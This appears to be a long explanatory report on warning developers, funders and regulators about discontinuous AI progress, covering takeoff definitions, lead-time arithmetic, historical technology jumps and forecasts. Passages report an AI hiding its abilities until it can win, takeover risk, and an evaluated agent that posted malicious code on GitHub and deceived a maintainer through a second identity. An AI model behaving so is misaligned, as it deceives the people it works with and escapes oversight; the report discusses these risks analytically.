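# Communicating the possibility of discontinuous AI progress to developers, funders and regulators

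## What abrupt AI progress means and why warnings of it must come early

Discontinuous progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is an abrupt rise in what AI systems can do, well above what their past rate of improvement would predict. Researchers disagree about how likely such a jump is on the way to systems that match or exceed human ability. Those who take the possibility seriously want the companies that build AI, the organisations that fund work on it and the governments that regulate it to prepare before a jump happens. They have to make this case while the evidence is still ambiguous, because by the time it is conclusive, it may be too late to prepare.

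Warnings of abrupt AI progress are difficult to communicate partly because speakers use "sudden", "fast" and "soon" almost interchangeably. A listener who picks the wrong meaning may prepare for the wrong thing.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who warns that AI progress will be sudden may mean that it will break from its trend, with some measure of ability landing far above the line through its earlier values, or that the trend is smooth but very steep. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separates these in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he discusses takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. He calls a takeoff fast if the rise is very rapid, and discontinuous if the rise is much faster than historical extrapolation would have predicted. A takeoff can therefore be both fast and continuous.

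Even the word "slow" is easily misunderstood here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares two common definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones months to years, and slow ones decades to centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An official who takes "slow" in Christiano's sense to mean what Bostrom means by it will misjudge the timescale by decades.

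A steep trend in AI progress is reason enough to prepare, even without a sudden jump. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point by comparing the capability of AI with the capability of the means of controlling it. The gap between them widens whenever AI capability grows faster, even if both grow smoothly. A widening gap may still be small, and how dangerous it becomes depends on how long AI capability keeps growing faster.

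The adviser might also mean that advanced AI is close. Progress could still be smooth or abrupt, since a steady trend could produce advanced AI in two years and a sudden jump could produce it after thirty. The researcher Tom Davidson distinguished timing from abruptness in November 2026, after an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

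The last possibility is a sudden effect on society. A company can improve a model step by step for a year, use it internally, and then release it to a public that has seen none of the steps. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a serious scenario, because outsiders would see little of the gains until the company deployed them. Public experience is a poor guide to takeoff speed in any case. Sarma (2017) insisted in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the term refers to how quickly the systems' intelligence changes, not how quickly the world around us appears to change.

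Smooth technical progress can also have abrupt consequences if it crosses a threshold. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one of them can reach the next island. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often with things people value, because developers will spend heavily to reach a threshold that promises large gains, and the cost offsets much of the gain. Conversely, a model can score highly but have only a modest effect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch AI's own index of AI capability.

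### Measuring a jump in years

A claim about a jump needs a unit, and the most useful one is time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, sized each discontinuity by how many years early a level of performance arrived:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In the group's own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For AI, the measure might be an index that rises ten points a year. If a new model beats the last record by 25 points after six months, that is two and a half years of progress in half a year, a discontinuity of two years.

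The subtraction at the end excludes progress that only catches up with the past trend. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once is not a discontinuity. Estimating the past rate takes judgement, because a straight line and an exponential curve through the same points can give very different answers. AI Impacts therefore marked as "robust" only those jumps that clearly departed from an established trend. It also recorded only discontinuities of at least ten years. That threshold suits a history of ships and bridges but is too coarse for AI policy, where two years can determine whether a safeguard is ready, as the worked case below illustrates.

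Recent AI data mostly show changes in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Even without a sudden jump by any single model, two years at the new rate bring as much progress as 3.8 years at the old one, which puts the best models 1.8 years ahead of the earlier trend. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

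OpenAI's pretraining loss, which the company published in November 2026, is harder to interpret. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

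In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then released the accumulated research in one model. If so, the old trend line was too flat because the company had stalled, and much of the break from it is OpenAI catching up. gw presents this as the default hypothesis but does not insist that it is true.

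The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of trend, and a warning that "progress has jumped" is almost meaningless unless it names the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Epoch AI connects the 2024 acceleration with that stage. This probably explains why Cotra and Denain could fit one slow line to OpenAI's loss through 2024 and 2025, while the capability index was already climbing at nearly double its former rate.

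Single models are the weakest evidence. When Anthropic's Mythos appeared to deliver six months of progress in two (a jump of four months, by the formula above), Todd listed several ordinary explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The result could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. Or the company may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would have brought some later progress forward.

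### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of. To be usable, a warning must reach someone who can act on it and be specific enough to act on.

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the dangerous capability it guards against is 36 months away on the current trend. A team that starts building today has 18 months to spare, so a jump equal to as much as 18 months of progress would still leave enough time. But if a jump equal to two years of progress happened today, the capability would be only 12 months away and the safeguard would be six months late.

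Anyone who waits for the jump before starting work will have at most 12 months for an 18-month job. If the jump comes today, 12 months remain. If it comes in six months, 30 months of trend progress are left, the jump covers 24 of them, and six months remain. If it comes a year from now or later, the capability arrives with the jump and the lead time is zero. If work starts today, the safeguard will be ready for any jump that comes after month 18 and at least partly in place for an earlier one.

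A lasting increase in the rate of progress is hardly easier to prepare for than a sudden jump. If the rate doubles today, the 36 months shrink to 18, which is just enough time to build the safeguard if work starts immediately. But nobody can be sure right away that the trend has changed. AI Impacts generally waited for a third data point before it accepted that a faster trend had begun. That is sensible when studying past trends, but here each month spent waiting for confirmation makes the safeguard a month late.

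Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments write contingency plans now and reassess them when observable triggers occur, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research. Governments could then respond faster because a plan would already exist when a trigger occurred. However, Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires. AI has already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

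### A rule for preparing under uncertainty

Preparing early means paying for something that may turn out to be unnecessary. A simple rule compares the two sides. Let *p* be the probability that the loss occurs if nobody prepares, *a* the share of the loss that preparation would avoid, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of preparing. Then prepare when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*

If preparation costs 1 and avoids 40% of a loss of 50, it saves 20 when the event happens. It is therefore worth funding if the probability of the event is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The expected saving is 2 at a probability of 10%, twice the cost, but only 0.4 at 2%, where the money is better spent elsewhere.

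The value of *p* is smaller than the probability of a jump, because a jump might not do harm. If the chance of a jump is 20%, and a jump would have a 25% chance of leading to the loss, *p* is 5%.

With a threshold this low, the dispute among researchers becomes one about how unlikely a discontinuity is. AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise considers the specific proposals for how one could arise unlikely. The company takes threshold effects most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks qualitatively different abilities all at once, but still expects their impact to be minimal. A reader can accept both judgements and still not know whether to prepare, because "unlikely" could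 mean 15% or 1%. Anyone who warns of a discontinuity, or dismisses such a warning, should therefore give a probability.

The rule is too simple in three ways. It treats *a* as fixed, but *a* depends on lead time. If a late start means that the safeguard avoids only 10% of the loss, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. The rule also ignores benefits that come without any jump. Sarma and colleagues argue that the expertise to evaluate AI systems and the means to track their progress are useful on almost any timeline, which lowers the true cost. Finally, the threshold depends heavily on *L*. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.05%, so a large enough estimate of the loss can justify almost any expense, even when a jump is very unlikely. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that the harms of excessive caution are easy to overlook because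 they are diffuse. These harms include compliance burdens that favour large firms, rules that obstruct defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody pursues.

The warning itself can also do damage. If that damage is 1 in the example above, the total cost is 2 and the threshold doubles to 10%.

### Who can act, and what a warning can cost

Warnings of abrupt progress go mainly to developers, funders and regulators, who control different things. Developers decide what to train, how quickly, and which safeguards must be in place before a model goes into use. They also see the evidence first, but Sarma and colleagues expect individual developers to be reluctant to share it for fear of competitors and regulators. Funders, including philanthropic foundations and government science agencies, decide what to spend money on and when. Grants can pay to train people and build measuring tools years before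 they are needed, but cannot stop a training run. Regulators control binding rules and emergency powers, and they usually need the longest notice. A company can easily postpone a model within twelve months, but that is probably too little time for a legislature that has yet to draft a bill.

The most obvious drawback of a warning is that it alarms people. Frightened decision-makers may rush to adopt a bad rule or conclude that nothing they do will help.

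A false alarm, which is a warning that is not followed by the event within the period stated, can lead to complacency. Even good forecasters raise false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster warns each time the probability of an event reaches exactly 5%, 19 in 20 of those warnings will be false alarms, even though each was worth acting on. The audience sees only the false alarms, and it cannot easily tell this forecaster from one who said 50% and was wrong unless the original warning included a probability and a date. A forecaster who leaves out the date can never be caught in a false alarm, but nobody can check the warning or plan around it.

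Of the drawbacks of warning, faster competition affects lead time most directly. Forecasts that powerful AI is near attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and so may speed up the development they describe. A rival company or government that hears a decisive capability is three years away may try to reach it in two. In the worked case, a warning that made developers work a third faster would cut the 36 months to 27, and the builder's margin would fall from 18 months to nine even before any jump.

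## The case put to safety researchers and funders, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how quickly AI would transform the world. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made the next one possible and the change took decades. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it far more capable than humans within a few hours to a few years. Thousands of people followed the debate, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

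Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. That looks less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Paul Christiano later argued the gradualist side in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a jump

Their best-known argument is about self-improvement. An AI system that can do AI research can build a better successor, which then does better research. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote the process as a ratio:

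rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In this formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in intelligence adds to optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, but if recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence does, growth slows. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, so researchers have since tried to estimate *r*, a number that indicates whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does all the research.

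Yudkowsky argued that AI self-improvement could shift very abruptly from fading to accelerating. In 2021, he and Christiano published a conversation between them, along with Yudkowsky's line-by-line reply to *Takeoff Speeds*. In the reply, he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Two piles with almost identical designs can behave very differently. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size over 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

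A jump could also come from finding a missing insight. Bostrom imagined that one key idea might elude programmers for a long time while they solved everything else. When somebody found it, AI might leap from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not simply slower versions of the Flyer, and AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go with what he considered a small amount of new technology.

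Both sides kept returning to an argument about apes. According to Astral Codex Ten, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The earlier increase made little difference to the world, while the later one led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The later increase took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the time since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. The comparison is forced, as the blog acknowledges, but it conveys why Yudkowsky did not expect a long period of almost-human AI.

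### Christiano's reply, and what each side expected people to notice

Christiano's central claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money, and that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He therefore expected AI to push economic growth to 50% a year before it reaches 100%, and thought the gap between the two would probably last years. He based his test for a slow takeoff on this reasoning. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

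Christiano replied to the comparison with apes that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology. A simple change that would have made them far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. AI Impacts gives the same answer and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations.

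Yudkowsky was not persuaded. The brain that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people can also design nuclear plants, so some modest change to an ape-like design must bring very broad ability. Christiano's reply explains why evolution was slow to find that change, but it does not show that AI developers will reach it in small, profitable steps. Developers can only optimise what they know how to build, and the argument from competition is weakest for an idea that nobody has had yet.

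They also disagreed about what the public would notice, which matters more to anyone who has to issue a warning. Christiano expected AI to cause upheaval well before it became dangerous, giving policymakers some time to respond, though perhaps only a few years. Yudkowsky pointed out that COVID-19 arrived in fairly predictable waves and governments still did not scramble to build more vaccine factories. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, and a capable AI with hostile aims to hide its abilities until it could win. Progress could then be smooth in the laboratory without the public seeing it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

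Neither man was certain. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Under the rule set out earlier, that is high enough to justify preparing. In the example given there, preparation was worth funding if the probability of the loss was above 5%. If a fast takeoff had a 25% chance of causing the loss, Christiano's estimate would put that probability at about 8%.

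### What the history of technology shows

By 2018 the two sides were trading analogies. Katja Grace, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), called the debate disappointing because so few people had changed their minds. She and her colleagues at AI Impacts had been looking for firmer evidence by studying how often technologies had improved suddenly in the past.

They collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered bounties. For each candidate they looked for a measure with historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day for Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then applied the formula given earlier to every data point to measure any jump in years of past progress.

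AI Impacts examined 38 trends in this way. Twenty contained a jump of at least ten years. Fifteen contained one of at least a hundred years, and in 12 of those the jump was a clear departure from the trend. Ten events caused all of these clear jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
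| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
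| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of discontinuous progress. On a scale where TNT scores 1, explosives took about a thousand years to improve from 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500. If the earlier trend was linear, explosives gained 0.0015 points a year, and the jump equalled three million years of progress. If it was exponential, explosives doubled in power every 500 years, and reaching 4,500 would have taken another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. That is close to the 7,000 years AI Impacts calculated from fuller data. The choice of curve changes the answer more than 500-fold, but the jump is large under any reasonable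 curve.

Even the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons did not show up in every measure. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence is weak. That fits the group's view that the things people pay for tend to improve more smoothly than technical scores do. But a smooth trend in explosive power per dollar would not have made nuclear weapons any less dangerous to cities in 1945.

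The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows a different mechanism. Ships had been getting faster for decades, by less than a quarter of a knot a year if the estimate of a 351-year jump is right. Aeroplanes improved much faster, but for their first 16 years they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aeroplanes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and the first crossing added all of that progress to the record at once.

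Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast the 1957 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. A ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to make the crossing, so the record would leap when rockets gained the range. There was much less warning of nuclear weapons, because by the time scientists understood that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

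### Does the base rate apply to AI?

AI Impacts judged a large discontinuity near human-level AI unlikely but called the question open. Grace wrote in 2018 that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about it expected a rapid local takeoff. AI Impacts also said it would take the missing-insight argument more seriously if intelligence proved unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions proved likely to cause jumps.

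AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress when it described the base rate as extremely low. By 2020 it had traced discontinuities of that size to 63 events, though most were in trends too unclear to be sure about. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not common.

How common large jumps are depends on whether they are measured against time or progress. Each trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or a 1% chance per decade, but such jumps made up about 14% of all the improvement in an average trend. The first figure is probably the better one for a person who expects AI to improve modestly over the next ten years. But if AI is about to improve a great deal in a short time, as nearly everyone in the takeoff debate assumes, a yearly rate from slower technologies could be much too low.

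The figures may also be too high. AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% that had a large, clear one is closer to an upper bound than an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent survey of 50 technologies, classifies 12 as having had a "big" discontinuity. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the survey's author supposes, the share falls to 8%.

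Discontinuities were also more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. A benchmark score is arguably a feature, while the value of the work an AI system does is closer to the purpose of building it. Based on the historical record, we would therefore expect more jumps in benchmarks than in usefulness.

AI Impacts examined two AI trends directly, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chess program four years ahead of the trend counted as smooth progress, although a jump of just two years was enough to make the safeguard late in the worked case above. The image-recognition trend also covered only two years before the tested system appeared.

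Jumps often accompany a lasting change of pace, which is more worrying for a planner. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer who sees a jump in AI capability should expect more fast progress to follow.

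The history of technologies such as ships does not test the argument from self-improvement, because faster ships did not design the next generation of ships. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world, which is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that this one will. It also said that quantitative models of the loop could make the argument strong if they pointed to very fast growth. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the more basic objection that even a perfect forecast of where a trend line will be in 2027 does not tell us what level on that line matters.

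### Davidson's number for a funder

Tom Davidson built a quantitative model of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts from the assumption that AI's abilities depend on the effective computing power used to train it:

effective compute = spending on training × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

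The model's user must estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all human jobs, and how much less would be enough for one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The other inputs are how fast spending, chips and algorithms improve, and how much AI speeds up that improvement as it takes over more of the work. The model then simulates progress over time. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks, which leads to better chips and algorithms and so increases effective compute further.

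As a simplified example, suppose that doing every job takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The transition would last four years. If automation raises growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the remaining hundredfold increase takes one year instead of two, and the transition lasts three years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's central estimate as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. It compares this to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

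For a funder, the figure is much more useful than an argument about apes, because it gives a lead time and lets a sceptic say which input is wrong. A sceptic who thinks the gap is 100 rather than 10,000, for example, can see that the transition in the simplified version would take 18 months instead of three years. But nobody can measure the gap until AI has crossed it.

The model cannot settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano because it assumes continuous progress, as Christiano does. In the model, abilities rise with effective compute, and no missing insight could make them jump. Three years is therefore an estimate for a continuous takeoff, and a funder who gives some weight to a discontinuity should plan for less than three years.

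### Which work a funder can leave until later

A foundation can invest its endowment, wait until researchers understand the problem better, and then make larger grants with fewer mistakes. This is a reasonable policy if takeoff lasts decades. But if Davidson's estimate is right, a foundation that waits until AI can do 20% of jobs has about three years left, which is less time than a doctorate takes. It could still buy computing power at that stage, but it would be too late to train researchers who needed to start five years earlier.

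The kind of takeoff expected also affects what funders should support. In Astral Codex Ten's account, someone who expects a sudden takeoff should fund technical safety research now, because the solution has to be complete before a dangerous system exists to test it on. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can count on some trial and error, and should put more into the ability of governments and companies to steer a long series of new technologies. A funder who gives a sudden takeoff a one-in-three chance, as Christiano did, has reason to fund both.

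In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examined the idea that many problems can safely be postponed because a future AI could help solve them. They argued that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after 30 years' worth of technical change.

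MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that society can hand some of the resulting problems to advanced AI, but not those where somebody makes a hard-to-reverse decision before such help exists or is trusted. A small group might use AI to seize power, for instance, and would then control the AI advisers too. Countries or companies might claim resources in space before there are rules for sharing them, or create digital beings whose interests matter morally before any law recognises them. These problems need early work even if the technical problem of making AI safe turns out to be solvable.

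Funders can leave a question for later if a better-informed successor, human or artificial, will still be free to answer it. Research on how to distribute the gains from new medicines can probably wait, but checks on who controls the first very capable systems cannot, nor can training the people who would design those checks.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and made the risks from it a priority. He acted on that probability without waiting for experts to agree, and did not need to believe that a sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. Davidson's model came well after that decision and so cannot explain it, though it may have influenced the timing of grants. Davidson's work does show that a funder responded to the takeoff debate by paying for better estimates.

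### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called the most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought it was "something like a coin flip" if developers continued as fast as possible, and he also saw a meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

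Christiano was more precise a few days later in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, and put the risk of takeover over the same year nearer to 10% than to 1%. The takeover estimate allows for a slowdown, so it would be wrong to divide one figure by the other. He wanted AI companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

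Christiano described a gradual mechanism, although this sounds like a conversion to Yudkowsky's view. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, reproduces excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In them, Christiano's main short-term concern is that AI development is increasingly automated, so the quantity and quality of the work going into it rise quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such a loop could produce faster and faster progress even with a fixed supply of hardware. The loop doesn't require a missing insight. Mowshowitz thought Christiano could have described almost the same world in 2016, apart from the dates.

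Christiano told the Toronto audience that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one of his examples, which came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub, then used a second identity to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. This fits Christiano's gradualist view of takeoff, in which weak and visible attempts at deception should come before strong ones. Yudkowsky had also allowed for such precursors, but he predicted that they would not stop anyone.

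The economic part of gradualism now looks doubtful. A four-year doubling of world output requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world has never come close. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output began to double every year soon afterwards, there would be almost no time for a four-year doubling to come first. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's own test, even if progress in the laboratory had been continuous throughout.

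*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how this can happen by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose AI initially accounts for 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, then more than quintuples in the fourth, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. A finance ministry watching only total output would see little before the second year and then have perhaps a year to react.

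Christiano told Patel that there was "very little chance" of a transition that looked smooth. The forecasts are therefore best read as predicting gradual technical progress, with much less confidence about how much warning there will be. They no longer include Hanson's timescale of decades, and one of the three scenarios also lacks the years of visible upheaval that Christiano once expected policymakers to have.

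Other forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of Christiano's. In a debate later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that the difference was not huge for practical purposes, since either figure justifies a serious plan. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) advises having a plan that works if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and does not fail if it takes longer.

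Christiano's warning had a probability and a date, but the headlines mostly left out the probability. The subtitle of Wells's article was that AI "will probably kill most of us", whereas Christiano had called takeover a coin flip under the fastest development and said it was reasonably likely that many people would die if it happened. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half. The title of Patel's interview included the phrase "could be 12 months away", while the one-in-three estimate was in the description underneath. By Christiano's estimate, superintelligence will probably not arrive by November 2027, and people who remember only the 12 months will think he was wrong.

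## Claims that abilities appear suddenly in larger models

Much of the takeoff debate relied on analogies to apes, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), from Google, DeepMind and two universities, published graphs that seemed to show sudden jumps in AI itself. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

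### What the graphs showed

Wei and colleagues drew eight graphs of test scores for language models from five families, on tasks that included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Each point is one model, with the computation used to train it on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. The scores stay close to those of random guessing while training computation grows many times over, and then rise well above them.

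Three-digit addition is the best-known example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports scores of 1% for a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed a change. Within two years, Google's PaLM succeeded without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. GPT-3's failure therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of this kind of model.

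The graphs make the rise look steeper than it is, because equal distances along the horizontal axis represent equal multiples of model size. On an ordinary axis, the gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters would fill 93% of the width, and the jump in addition scores would look like a long slope. No GPT-3 model falls inside that gap, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the ability appeared abruptly or built up steadily.

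The graphs show how abilities change with model size, not over time. OpenAI, for example, presented the small and large versions of GPT-3 together in 2020. A rise from one model size to the next gives less warning if developers move between those sizes quickly.

### How the finding reached policymakers

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes the letter's warning of a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

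In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group of 24 researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks, made the claim more carefully. They reprinted one of Wei's charts and wrote that "specific capabilities can significantly improve quite suddenly in general-purpose models". They added that researchers disputed this, and they discussed the criticism in an appendix. They wanted developers to assess risks before deployment, let outside experts examine their models and avoid large jumps in capability between generations.

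Their case for regulation holds whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually. A dangerous ability that grows smoothly will still surprise a developer who never tests for it, and users often find new abilities after release. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* likewise advised policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have dangerous abilities that today's systems mostly lack, which is advice that also applies if progress is gradual.

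*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published in October 2023 for its AI Safety Summit, also reprinted Wei's graphs. It described cases in which "models were not showing any signs of improvement before a certain scale" and then improved suddenly. It called the interpretation of these cases contested, which was fair, but "any signs" is too strong. Wei and colleagues had checked six of the tasks with a finer measure, the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. Small models were improving on that measure even while their test scores stayed near chance.

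The same government paper reports that training computation grew 55-million-fold in a decade, or about sixfold a year. OpenAI used roughly 13 times as much computation for the largest GPT-3 as for the 13-billion-parameter version, which is about a year and a half of growth at that rate. A year and a half would be short notice for a regulator even if developers trained every size in between, but they usually skip most of them.

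### How a scoring rule can create a jump

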